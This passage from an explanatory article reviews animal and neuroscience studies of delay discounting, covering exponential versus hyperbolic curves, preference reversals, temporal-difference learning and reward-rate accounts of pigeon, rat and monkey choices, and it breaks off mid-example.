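# What animal and neuroscience studies of delay discounting imply for modeling reward-driven agents

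## What is delay discounting, and why does its shape matter?

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's present value as the wait for it grows. A pigeon that takes two pellets of food now, when a short wait would have brought four, has discounted the larger meal. Rats, monkeys and people often make the same kind of choice, according to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*. Economists study discounting to explain saving and borrowing, psychologists measure it in the laboratory, and computer scientists write it into programs that learn from reward. These programs normally use an exponential curve, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its remaining value with each second of delay. A hyperbola, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out, usually fits animals' choices better.

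### The exponential and the hyperbola

A discount function D(t) gives the fraction of its immediate value that a reward keeps when it arrives after a delay t. A reward available at once keeps everything, so D(0) = 1, and a reward of size A at delay t has a present value of A × D(t). The exponential form is

D(t) = exp(−rt)

where r is the discount rate per unit of time. It goes back to a model of utility that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. The hyperbolic form is

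D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. The constant k has a convenient reading: at a delay of 1/k, the reward has lost half its value.

The table compares a hyperbola with k = 0.2 per second and an exponential with r = 0.139 per second. Both curves reach one half at 5 seconds.

| Delay (s) | Exponential D(t) | Hyperbolic D(t) | Exponential local rate (per s) | Hyperbolic local rate (per s) |
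|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.139 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.139 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.139 | 0.067 |
| 30 | 0.016 | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.029 |

The hyperbolic and exponential curves stay within 0.05 of each other for delays up to 5 seconds, so they would be hard to tell apart in an experiment that used only such delays. At 30 seconds, the reward's value is about nine times as high under the hyperbola as under the exponential.

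The last two columns show the local discount rate, −D′(t)/D(t), which is the fraction of the remaining value that a reward loses per extra unit of delay. For the exponential, D′(t) = −r exp(−rt), and dividing by D(t) leaves r at every delay. For the hyperbola, D′(t) = −k/(1 + kt)², so the local rate is k/(1 + kt), which starts at k and shrinks toward zero. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* uses this rate to separate two things that "impatience" can mean, impulsivity (a high local rate) and inconsistency (a local rate that changes with delay). An exponential agent with r = 2 per second would be perfectly consistent but extremely impulsive, since a reward one second away would keep only 14% of its value.

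Economists also use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which treats an immediate reward separately from all later ones. D(0) = 1, and D(t) = β × γ^t at every later time step t, with β and γ both between 0 and 1. Any delay reduces the reward's value by the fraction 1 − β, on top of an ordinary exponential decline. A smoother alternative adds two exponentials, a fast one that shapes the decline at short delays and a slow one that shapes it at long delays.

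### Preference reversal

Because the local rate changes with delay, an animal can switch from preferring a larger-later reward to preferring a smaller-sooner one as both get closer. This switch is called a preference reversal. Suppose an animal with the hyperbola from the table can have 2 units of food after 1 second or 4 units after 10 seconds. The smaller reward is worth 2/1.2 = 1.67 and the larger one 4/3 = 1.33, so the animal takes the 2 units. If both waits are 20 seconds longer, the 2 units are worth 2/5.2 = 0.38 and the 4 units are worth 4/7 = 0.57, so the animal prefers to wait for the 4 units. As time passes, the two values meet when the smaller reward is 4 seconds away, and after that the animal prefers the smaller one, even though only the delays have changed.

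The exponential from the table cannot produce one. Its values for the near pair are 1.74 and 1.00. Twenty extra seconds divide both by 16, which gives 0.109 and 0.063, and the smaller reward still wins by the same ratio. In general, with x seconds added to both delays, the ratio of the two values is

[2 exp(−r(1 + x))] / [4 exp(−r(10 + x))] = ½ exp(9r)

and x has dropped out. A more patient exponential agent, with r below 0.077 per second, would choose the 4 units, but it would choose them at every distance. For the hyperbola x does not cancel. As x grows the ratio falls toward one half, the plain ratio of the amounts, so from far enough away the larger reward always wins.

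The economist Robert Strotz proved the general result in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He considered a consumer who plans future spending and can revise the plan later. If the discount depends on how far off a date is, the consumer will always keep to the original plan only if the discount function is exponential, because only an exponential has a constant logarithmic rate of change. Conflict arises when getting closer to two dates changes their relative weights. Caring more about champagne on a birthday than on other days creates no conflict, because the birthday's extra weight stays the same as the date approaches.

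An agent that foresees its own preference reversal has a reason to restrict its later choices. Twenty seconds earlier, the hyperbolic animal in the example would gain by giving up as much as 1.3 of the 4 units if that removed the 2-unit option from the later choice. Psychologists call this precommitment, and *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) traces it to this kind of reversal. An exponential agent has no reason to precommit, because its later choice will match its present preference.

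Reversals are weaker evidence for the hyperbola than they first appear, because quasi-hyperbolic discounting produces them too. So does exponential discounting, if the smaller reward is discounted at a higher rate than the larger one. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* points this out but counts it as a drawback that this account needs two constants where the hyperbola needs one. With rates of 0.2 per second for the smaller reward and 0.1 for the larger, the near pair above is worth 1.64 and 1.47, but adding 20 seconds to both delays reverses the preference, with values of 0.03 and 0.20. The human evidence is also mixed. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes an experiment in which people chose healthy snacks more often a week ahead than at the moment of eating, as a hyperbola would predict, but it also lists later studies that challenge the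 hyperbolic explanation of such switches. A reversal does count against a single exponential rate applied without error to every reward.

### Value and the temporal-difference update

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step the agent is in some state, a description of its current situation such as "the light has been on for two seconds". It takes an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to the next state. The value of a state is the sum of the rewards the agent can expect from there on, each scaled down by its delay:

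V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E means the average over everything uncertain, r₀ is the reward on the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value kept for each step of delay. With γ = 0 only the current reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost in full. A factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

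Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates these values without waiting to see how everything turns out. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent computes a reward prediction error and uses it to correct the old estimate:

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = V(s) + α × error

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. For example, suppose an agent moves through a chain of three states, A, B and C, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. All values start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. On the first pass, the only error occurs at the reward, and V(C) rises to 0.5. On the second pass, the move from B to C produces an error of 0.45 because C now has value, and V(B) rises to 0.225. V(A) first rises on the third pass. After many passes, the errors inside the chain disappear, and the values settle at 1 for C, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for A.

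Those final values lie on an exponential, and Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, stress that this shape comes from the TD update itself and is not an arbitrary choice. The update's only information about the future is V(s′), a single number that could represent a small reward soon or a large one much later. The update multiplies V(s′) by γ in either case, so a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. A hyperbola would need a multiplier that depends on the remaining wait. With k = 0.2 per second, adding one second to the wait should multiply value by 0.833 if the reward was immediate, by 0.933 if it was 9 seconds away, and by 0.971 if it was 29 seconds away. V(s′) alone does not determine which multiplier to use.

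Using the hyperbolic formula in the update does not solve the problem. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, simulated an agent that applied the formula to each change of state. When a ten-step wait was treated as one long state, the agent's choices were hyperbolic. When the same wait was split into ten short states, the agent multiplied by 1/(1 + k) ten times, and its choices became exponential. With k = 0.2 per step, a reward ten steps away would keep 33% of its value in the first case and 16% in the second.

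A discount factor γ applies per time step, so how patient it makes an agent depends on how long the step is. If a step lasts Δt seconds, the fraction of value kept per second is γ^(1/Δt). With 50-millisecond steps, a γ of 0.99 keeps about 82% of a reward's value per second (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The time constant, τ = −Δt/ln γ, is the delay at which a reward's value has fallen to about 37%, and it is a rough measure of the agent's time horizon. In this example it is about 5 seconds, but with one-second steps the same γ gives about 100 seconds. Comparing a program's γ with an animal's discount rate requires this conversion first, and for many programs, such as board-game players, steps have no natural length in seconds.

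### Learning rule, neural signal and behavior

The word "discounting" can refer to three things. One is the discount factor, γ, in a learning rule. In an artificial agent, the programmer sets this factor, and not always to express how much the future should matter. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, note that the size of γ affects how stably an algorithm learns, and that researchers have come to treat it as a setting to tune. In an animal, the factor is part of a hypothesis about how the brain learns.

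Discounting can also be visible in a neural signal. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal the reward prediction error, and *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reviews the history of this idea. When a cue unexpectedly announces a reward some seconds away, the prediction jumps, and under TD learning the size of the jump tracks the reward's discounted value. Responses to cues for different delays therefore trace out a discount curve. That curve describes those neurons in that task, and recordings elsewhere in the same brain may give a different one. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports different horizons in different parts of the rat striatum, which receives dopamine.

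An apparent discount function is the curve that describes an agent's choices, whatever process inside the agent produces them. Experimenters estimate it by finding indifference points, the delays or amounts at which the subject picks two options equally often, and fitting a formula to them. As *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* explains, the fit often assumes that value rises in proportion to amount. If an animal that is already half full values 4 units of food at less than twice the value of 2 units, that assumption can make the animal look more impatient than it is.

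A curve found at one of these levels may not appear at another. The agent with the ten short states had a hyperbola in its learning rule, but its choices followed an exponential. Conversely, Masset and colleagues trained agents whose learned values were all exponential but whose final reports of value followed a hyperbola. Even so, researchers have seldom connected the levels, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) observes that psychology and reinforcement learning have developed their models of discounting mostly independently.

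Animals choose as if their discount rate fell with delay, a pattern the psychologist James Mazur measured in pigeons. But the learning rule most often used to explain animals' dopamine signals has a constant discount rate. Either the brain does not learn by the simple form of that rule, or something between the learned values and the measured choices changes the shape of the discount curve. The answer also matters for artificial agents, because many of them learn by the same rule.

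## What curves do pigeons and rats produce?

Experiments with pigeons gave the first good evidence against a single exponential discount rate. A hungry pigeon will peck a lit disc, called a key, to get a few seconds' access to a hopper of grain, and experimenters set the size of the reward by how long the hopper stays up. The early experiments tested whether a bird's preference changes as two rewards get closer in time. Later ones measured how long an animal will wait for a given gain, which tests the curve's shape more precisely.

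### Commitment and reversal in pigeons

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, offered pigeons 2 seconds of access to grain immediately or 4 seconds of access after a 4-second wait. The birds always took the immediate reward. The experimenters then added an earlier choice between two keys. After a delay of T seconds, one key led to the same two options and the other led to the larger reward alone. When T was short, the birds kept both options and then took the small reward, but when T was long, they chose the key that left only the larger one.

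Hyperbolic discounting predicts roughly the T at which a pigeon should switch. At the first peck, the small reward is T seconds away and the large one is T + 4 seconds away. If value is proportional to amount, the two rewards have equal value when 2/(1 + kT) = 4/(1 + k(T + 4)), which gives T = 4 − 1/k. A pigeon with k = 1 per second should therefore switch at 3 seconds. A pigeon that discounts exponentially and takes the small reward when it is immediate should keep both options at every T.

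In *Impulse Control in Pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) gave pigeons a key that brought a small meal immediately if pecked and a larger meal later if left alone. Most birds pecked it on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then lit a key of another color earlier in the trial, and pecking it kept the small-meal key from appearing. Three of the ten birds learned to peck this early key consistently. They stopped when pecking it no longer blocked the small-meal key, so they were not just pecking whatever lit up. Because only three birds learned this, the experiment is better evidence that pigeons can learn to precommit than that they usually do.

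Both experiments test whether a bird's preference changes within a trial, because an early peck prevents the choice the bird would make seconds later. But a bird that has removed the small reward cannot then show that it would have taken it, so the evidence for the later preference comes from other trials. *Commitment using punishment* (1996) provided that evidence within the same trial. Its pigeons could commit to the larger reward by choosing a pair of options in which taking the smaller reward brought punishment. After committing, they could still take the smaller reward and be punished, and occasionally they did.

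In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) instead compared separate delay conditions. Six pigeons chose between 2 seconds of grain after D seconds and 4 seconds of grain after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whichever key the bird pecked, so taking the early reward did not bring the next trial sooner. D started at 0.01 seconds for all six birds. For three of them, it then rose through 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds and returned to 0.01. For the other three, it went straight to 12 seconds and then decreased in steps. The series took 320 sessions over 11 months.

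All six birds took the small reward at first, then chose the large one on most or all trials once D was long enough. They switched when D was between 0.01 and 8 seconds. When D returned to 0.01 seconds, four birds went back to the small reward on nearly every trial, but the other two kept choosing the large one. Those two may have carried over a habit from the preceding months, which is a risk whenever conditions change so slowly.

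Exponential discounting with random choice errors would not explain the result. As both delays grow, the two discounted values shrink together, so choices could approach an even split, but they would not switch to the large reward on almost every trial.

In an *Annotated Bibliography* of this work, Ainslie wrote that the 1974 findings only implied a temporary preference and that the 1981 experiment demonstrated it directly. The 1981 experiment did record the birds' choices at each delay, but no bird chose between the same two meals both well in advance and shortly before they were due. The reversal is therefore a comparison between choices made weeks apart. A later pigeon experiment, whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, tested shorter and longer waits in the same session. With red keys, the small reward came after 1 second and the large one after 10. With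 green keys, both waits were longer by the same amount. The birds preferred the small reward on red keys, but they preferred the large one on green keys when the added time was long enough. Because this difference appeared within a session, slow drift over months cannot explain it.

### Measuring an indifference point

The hyperbola is not the only curve that produces preference reversals. To tell the candidates apart, an experimenter needs indifference points, and in 1987 James Mazur published a way to find them by letting the animal's own choices change the delay. Cardinal, Daw and colleagues (2002), in *Local analysis of behaviour in the adjusting-delay task*, describe the usual form of this adjusting-delay procedure:

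1. One option, the standard, gives a small reward after a fixed delay. The other gives a larger reward after a delay that the program can change.
2. Trials come in blocks of four. The first two trials present one option each, so that the animal experiences both current delays.
3. The last two trials offer both options.
4. If the animal picks the larger reward both times, the program lengthens its delay. If it picks the smaller reward both times, the program shortens the delay. One choice of each leaves the delay alone.
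5. The blocks continue over many sessions until the delay settles, and its average over the stable period is the indifference point.

The change per block is often 1 second, as in *Impulsive Choice Predicts Poor Working Memory in Male Rats*. Repeating the procedure with a different standard delay gives another indifference point.

The method depends on the animal noticing the changing delay, and Cardinal and colleagues found little sign that their rats did. In 80 daily sessions, eight rats chose between one sucrose pellet immediately and two after the adjusting delay. The group average looked fairly stable at 10 to 15 seconds, but individual rats' delays wandered across most of the permitted range. The rats chose the two pellets about as often when the delay was long as when it was short. The researchers also tested whether delays from many trials back influenced choice, and found no consistent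 effect across the group.

Cardinal and colleagues then simulated animals that chose at random under the rules Mazur had used with pigeons in 1988. The simulated animals met Mazur's criteria for a stable delay after an average of 15 sessions, compared with 14 for the real pigeons. Meeting those criteria is therefore not enough to show that an animal is weighing delay against amount.

Other rats did better in *Aging impairs deliberation and behavioral flexibility in inter-temporal choice*, where they ran laps past a smaller-sooner and a larger-later option, and the delay to the larger reward adjusted to their choices. The starting delay varied widely across sessions, but when the larger reward was three pellets, the rats brought the delay to around 10.5 seconds within 40 laps and kept it there for the next 60. Random choices would not make such different starting delays converge.

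The adjusting-amount procedure fixes the delay and changes the size of the immediate reward instead. In *Delay Discounting of Qualitatively Different Reinforcers in Rats* (Calvert, Green and Myerson, 2010), five rats chose between a smaller number of food pellets after half a second and 10 or 30 pellets after a longer delay. The smaller number started at one. It rose by one after a block in which the rat chose the delayed reward on both free trials, and fell by one after a block in which it chose the immediate reward on both. Each delay was tested for at least 150 blocks, and the average immediate amount over the last 50 was the indifference point. If value is proportional to amount, each indifference point directly gives a point on the discount function. For example, if a rat is indifferent between 5 pellets now and 10 pellets after 8 seconds, then D(8) = 0.5.

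Calvert and colleagues did this at delays of 2, 4, 8 and 24 seconds. A new trial began 70 seconds after each choice, whichever lever the rat had pressed. Without equal trial lengths, an animal can earn more food per minute by taking the small reward and starting the next trial sooner.

In *Tradeoffs among delay, rate, and amount of reinforcement*, Mazur (2000) used both procedures with pigeons and found similar effects of delay. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. For example, an animal that ignores an adjusting delay might still notice the difference between two pellets and eight.

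### The slope test

Adjusting-delay experiments can separate the hyperbola from the exponential without fitting either curve. Suppose an animal is indifferent between a smaller reward A₁ after delay D₁ and a larger reward A₂ after delay D₂. For a hyperbolic animal,

A₁/(1 + kD₁) = A₂/(1 + kD₂)

and solving for D₂ gives

D₂ = (A₂/A₁ − 1)/k + (A₂/A₁)D₁

A graph of D₂ against D₁ is a straight line with slope A₂/A₁. For an exponential animal,

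A₁ exp(−rD₁) = A₂ exp(−rD₂)

and taking logarithms gives

D₂ = D₁ + ln(A₂/A₁)/r

which is a line with slope 1. Suppose the choice is between one pellet and three, and the experimenter adds a second to the wait for the one pellet. The exponential animal will then accept one more second of waiting for the three pellets. The hyperbolic animal will accept three more.

The table shows the predictions of a hyperbola with k = 0.2 per second and an exponential with r = 0.139 per second. Both curves fall to half the immediate value at a delay of 5 seconds.

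| Rewards | Hyperbolic slope | Hyperbolic D₂ when D₁ = 0 s | Hyperbolic D₂ when D₁ = 10 s | Exponential slope | Exponential D₂ when D₁ = 0 s | Exponential D₂ when D₁ = 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 1 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 1 or 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 1 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 or 3 | 3 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 1 | 7.9 | 17.9 |

When the smaller reward is immediate, the two models make similar predictions, and identical ones for a choice between one pellet and two. Their predictions differ more as the standard delay grows, so an experiment in which the smaller reward is always immediate misses most of the difference.

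Exponential discounting is hard to reconcile with the data because it predicts a slope of 1 whatever the rate r, which affects only the intercept, the value of D₂ when D₁ is zero. Assuming that three pellets are worth only twice as much as one to a partly sated animal replaces ln 3 with ln 2, which also changes only the intercept. So does a constant preference for one key, if it multiplies that option's value. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting fails the test too, because once both rewards lie beyond the first time step, β multiplies both values and cancels, leaving a slope of 1.

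Mazur and Biondi (2009), in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, ran this test on both species. The animals chose between one and two food rewards, one and three, or two and three, depending on the condition. Mazur and Biondi held one option's delay constant, adjusted the other many times a session, and plotted the indifference delays for each pair of amounts. In both species, the slopes depended on the ratio of the amounts, as the hyperbola predicts, and were incompatible with a slope of 1 for every pair.

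Animals that ignored the adjusting delay could have produced these lines, but only if their bias toward the adjusting option shifted by the right amount with each change in the standard delay, and at a different rate for each pair of rewards. In the simulations by Cardinal and colleagues, a fixed bias toward the adjusting option raised its final delay, and the rise was roughly linear over a narrow range of biases. The required shifts seem unlikely to have happened by coincidence in two species, though a trial-by-trial check of the kind Cardinal and colleagues recommend would be better evidence than this argument.

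In *Rats' choices between one and two delayed reinforcers*, Mazur (2007) tested the curves another way. One lever gave a rat two rewards, each after its own fixed delay, and the other gave a single reward after an adjusting delay. If the two rewards come after 5 and 15 seconds, their hyperbolic values with k = 0.2 are 0.5 and 0.25, and a single reward matches their total of 0.75 if it comes after 1.7 seconds. With r = 0.139, the exponential values add up to about 0.625, and the matching delay is 3.4 seconds. The hyperbolic model described the rats' choices well and the exponential did not. A reciprocal equation, in which value is inversely proportional to delay, also failed. This result matters because the reciprocal gives the same slopes as the hyperbola in the test above and differs only in having no intercept.

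### Reward size and species

The version of the exponential that can produce preference reversals, with a higher rate for the smaller reward, can also pass the slope test. If the smaller reward has rate r₁ and the larger one a lower rate r₂, the indifference line becomes

D₂ = (r₁/r₂)D₁ + ln(A₂/A₁)/r₂

and its slope is r₁/r₂. To match the hyperbola for one pellet against three, the animal would have to discount the single pellet three times as steeply.

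People discount small rewards more steeply than large ones, which psychologists call the magnitude effect. In *Discounting of delayed food rewards in pigeons and rats*, Green, Myerson and colleagues (2004) looked for this effect using the adjusting-amount procedure. The delayed reward ranged from 5 to 32 pellets for pigeons and from 5 to 20 for rats, at delays of 1 to 32 seconds. A simple hyperbola described the choices of both species, and the discount rate did not vary systematically with the amount. If rates fell in proportion to reward size, as the rescued exponential requires, the rate for the smallest reward should have been about six times the rate for the largest in pigeons and four times in rats, differences that would have been hard to miss.

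Calvert and colleagues repeated the search with food of different quality, because rats' discounting might depend on how much they like a reward even if it does not depend on the reward's size. Their rats chose sucrose pellets over pellets made mostly of cellulose on about 97% of trials in the first preference test. But they did not discount the better food consistently more or less steeply, and their discounting did not differ systematically between 10 and 30 pellets. The magnitude effect in humans lets an exponential model explain the results of some reversal experiments, but these studies do not support the same explanation for pigeons and rats.

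Pigeons discount more steeply than rats. The intercept of the hyperbolic indifference line is (A₂/A₁ − 1)/k, so a lower k raises the line without changing its slope. From the intercepts, Mazur and Biondi estimated that a reward may lose value four or five times more slowly for rats than for pigeons. If k is 1 per second for a pigeon, it would wait 1 second for two pellets instead of taking one immediately. A rat with a fifth of that k would wait 5 seconds. Mazur's earlier comparison gave a factor of three or four, and Green and colleagues also found higher rates in pigeons. The factor is approximate and less well established than the shared shape of the curves, because pigeons peck keys while rats press levers, and comparisons across experiments can mix differences in method with differences between species.

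### Contrary results and the limits of curve fitting

An exponential curve fitted the choices of three monkeys better than a hyperbola in 85% of cases in *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices* (Martinez, Pasquereau and colleagues, 2020). The monkeys chose between 0.12 mL of apple juice at once and 0.28 mL after one of six delays, the longest being 9 seconds for one monkey and 12 for the other two. The median score on Akaike's information criterion, where lower is better, was 306 for the exponential and 311 for the hyperbola. Both models had the same number of free parameters, so the difference comes from fit alone. The difference is small, and Martinez and colleagues say that both curves came close to the monkeys' choices in most sessions, but an advantage that appears in 85% of cases is unlikely to be pure chance.

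However, the experiment was poorly suited to distinguishing the curves. The small reward was always immediate, so the experiment could not vary the standard delay and measure a slope. One monkey's exponential rate of 0.17 per second implies indifference at about 5 seconds, and a hyperbola with k = 0.27 per second passes through the same point. The two curves then differ only in how strongly the monkey should prefer one option at other delays, and a parameter for random error in choice can account for part of that difference. Also, only 0.8 seconds separated trials, so a monkey that took the small reward reached its next choice sooner, and its measured discounting may include a preference for faster trials.

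Rat experiments often have the same problem with short delays. *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails* fitted a hyperbola to rats' indifference points at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds and reported a k with a magnitude of 0.081. An exponential with r = 0.057 per second stays within about 0.04 of that hyperbola at all six delays. In an adjusting-amount experiment with a 10-pellet reward, 0.04 is less than half a pellet. Calvert and colleagues changed the immediate reward one pellet at a time, and their criterion for indifference allowed five-block averages to differ from the overall mean by up to two pellets. Averaging over 50 blocks makes the estimate more precise, but a good hyperbolic fit over such a short range of delays is weak evidence that an exponential would have fit worse.

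A good fit is even less informative when the curve has extra free parameters. A curve with two constants will usually fit at least as well as a special case of it with one, however the animal discounts delay. Researchers often raise the hyperbola's denominator to a power when modeling human choices, which adds a second constant. Calvert and colleagues note that this is rarely necessary for animal data, and when Mazur added an exponent to the delay in the 2007 rat study, the predictions barely improved. The one-constant hyperbola's success in pigeons and rats therefore does not depend on extra parameters.

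Green and Snyderman (1980), in *Choice between Rewards Differing in Amount and Delay*, found a pattern in pigeons that neither hyperbolic nor exponential discounting predicts. They offered 2 seconds of grain after a shorter delay or 6 seconds after a longer one, and lengthened both delays while keeping their ratio fixed. When the longer delay was six or three times the shorter, preference for the larger reward fell as the delays grew. When the ratio was 3:2, preference for the larger reward rose, but both curves predict a fall. At that ratio, with a shorter delay of d, the hyperbolic value of the larger reward relative to the smaller is 3(1 + kd)/(1 + 1.5kd), which falls from 3 toward 2 as d grows. The exponential ratio, 3 exp(−0.5rd), also falls. Green and Snyderman measured preference by how the birds divided their pecks between two keys before either delay began, so preference may also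 have depended on the time spent at that earlier stage, which a discount function alone does not account for.

Averaging across animals could also make a group's curve look roughly hyperbolic even if each animal discounts exponentially. If one rat discounts at 0.05 per second and another at 0.5, the local discount rate of their average curve starts at 0.275 and falls toward 0.05 as the delay grows, because the impatient rat contributes less and less of the remaining value.

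Calvert and colleagues fitted each rat separately, and the hyperbola accounted for between 49% and 98% of the variance in value. Four points from one rat can be noisy, as the low end shows, and these fits alone do not rule out exponential discounting in every animal. The slope test is stronger evidence because if every animal discounted exponentially, each would have an indifference line with slope 1, and the average of those lines would also have slope 1, however much the rates differed. Averaging across animals therefore cannot produce the slopes that Mazur and Biondi found, or explain why each of Ainslie and Herrnstein's six pigeons reversed its own preference. Averaging over several exponential rates within a single animal could still explain these results, because that animal's combined discount function would not be exponential.

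## Are the animals impatient, or pursuing a high reward rate?

A discount function assigns value to a reward based on its size and delay. In most animal experiments, however, the animal makes the same kind of choice hundreds of times, and what it chooses can affect how soon it gets to choose again. An animal that takes two pellets now over four later might care less about later food, or it might be trying to get as much food per hour as possible but misjudging how long each option takes.

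### Time after the reward

Suppose an animal always chooses an option that pays r after a delay t, and then waits b seconds for its next choice. Its reward rate is

r/(t + b) = (r/b) × 1/(1 + t/b)

If b is the same for every option, ranking options by reward rate gives the same order as discounting them with a hyperbola whose k is 1/b. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* (Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler, 2014) describes how behavioral ecologists used this match to explain hyperbolic choices without an innate discount function. For example, the indifference point of the monkey in the study by Martinez and colleagues implied a k of 0.27 per second. The monkey would have been maximizing its rate of juice if everything in a trial except the delay took 3.7 seconds.

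Experimenters usually try to remove this incentive by making trials equally long. They do this by adjusting the post-reward delay, the wait between receiving a reward and the next chance to choose (Sato, Sakai and Hirata, *Computerized Intertemporal Choice Task in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) With/Without Postreward Delay*). An animal that maximizes its long-run reward rate should then always take the larger reward, but Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons and Calvert and colleagues' rats did not always do so. Namboodiri and colleagues describe such results as a direct challenge to long-run rate maximization.

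A modified version of the theory survives this challenge. Suppose the animal seeks a high reward rate but gives each second after the reward a weight w of less than 1. If T is the time from one choice to the next, the post-reward delay is T − t, and the animal ranks options by

r/(t + w(T − t)) = (r/wT) × 1/(1 + kt), with k = (1 − w)/(wT)

An animal with w = 1 has a k of zero and always takes the larger reward. With w = 0.1 and 10-second trials, k is 0.9 per second. The animal would then choose 2 units after 1 second instead of 4 units after 5 seconds, and earn half as much food as it could. The rule produces an exact hyperbola, so the slope test that ruled out a single exponential cannot distinguish it from hyperbolic discounting.

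Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013) estimated this weight in monkeys in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*. In their standard task, described in *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, the delays before and after the reward always added up to 6 seconds. In another version, the post-reward delay was the same after either choice and lasted 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 seconds. The monkeys responded to post-reward delays, but in both versions they chose as if those delays were much shorter than they were.

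The researchers then made the post-reward delay easier to notice by giving a small extra reward at its end, and the monkeys chose the larger-later option more often. Discounting does not readily explain this change. Trials were equally long, so the extra reward came at the same time after either choice and added the same amount to both discounted values. But it gave a monkey that had failed to notice when the trial ended a reason to count the whole trial when comparing the options.

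The low weight on post-reward delays is, by itself, weaker evidence of a mistake. An animal that discounts future rewards and also values those from later trials should dislike a longer post-reward delay, because it postpones the later rewards. It should dislike a longer delay before the reward even more, because that postpones the next reward as well. Such an animal would appear to underweight post-reward delays even if it timed them perfectly.

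Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, found a similar neglect in starlings, whose choices followed the reward rate over the time between choosing and eating and depended little on the time after the meal. There are at least two proposed explanations for why animals treat these delays differently. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes a model in which precise timing takes effort, so an agent times the delay before the reward more carefully because it has more control over the outcome then. *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, a review, suggests instead that animals have trouble learning about post-reward delays, and concludes that standard tasks may greatly overestimate discounting.

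### Leaving a patch

If animals misunderstand padded trials, they should do better in a task with a more natural structure. Ecologists have long studied patch foraging, in which an animal feeds in a patch that yields less and less food and must decide when to travel to a fresh one. According to Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, the animal maximizes its long-run reward rate by leaving when the rate from staying falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. An animal that discounts should stay longer, because the food in the next patch comes later.

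In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) gave four rhesus monkeys a standard choice task and a foraging task in the same sessions. In the standard choice task, the color of a bar on a screen showed the size of the reward, from 75 to 212 microliters of fluid, and the bar's height showed the delay, from 0 to 6 seconds. A delay after the reward brought every trial to 6 seconds, and the next trial began one second later.

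In the patch task, a monkey's first harvest from a patch gave it 333 microliters after 0.6 seconds, and each later harvest gave about 22 microliters less. If the monkey left, it got no reward and waited 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, a delay fixed for the session, before the patch was full again. With the 8-second delay, and ignoring the monkey's reaction time, a harvest takes about 1.7 seconds and a move takes 9.1. The ninth harvest yields 157 microliters, or 92 per second, and the tenth yields 135, or 79 per second. A monkey that leaves after nine harvests averages about 90 microliters per second, so to maximize its reward rate it should leave before the tenth. With the 12.8-second delay, the average is low enough that the tenth harvest is worth taking.

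The monkeys' choices in the standard task gave k values from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a reward lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. Blanchard and Hayden used these values to predict when each monkey would leave a patch, and all four left much earlier than predicted. The marginal value theorem, which has no adjustable parameters, predicted their behavior better. After the researchers excluded extreme cases, most of which were probably accidental departures on the first trial, three monkeys stayed slightly too long and the fourth was close to optimal. A monkey's k on a given day did not predict how long it stayed in patches that day. The correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.24, and none was statistically significant.

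These results are hard to explain if k measures a stable preference about time. If the monkeys instead sought a high reward rate but underweighted the time after the reward, the formula for equal trials converts each k into the weight they gave that time. With 7 seconds from one choice to the next, a k of 0.38 corresponds to a weight of 0.27, and a k of 0.77 to a weight of 0.16. The standard task alone cannot show which description is right, because both fit its choices equally well. However, three monkeys overstayed slightly, so they may also have had a mild preference for early reward.

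David Stephens and Dack Anderson had proposed a simpler rule in *The adaptive value of preference for immediacy* (2001). Under their short-term rule, an animal picks the option with the highest reward per second up to the next meal and ignores everything after it. The rule can fail badly in a standard choice task but works well in a patch. Suppose travel to a patch takes 20 seconds, and the animal can get 2 units of food after 5 seconds there or 4 units after 15:

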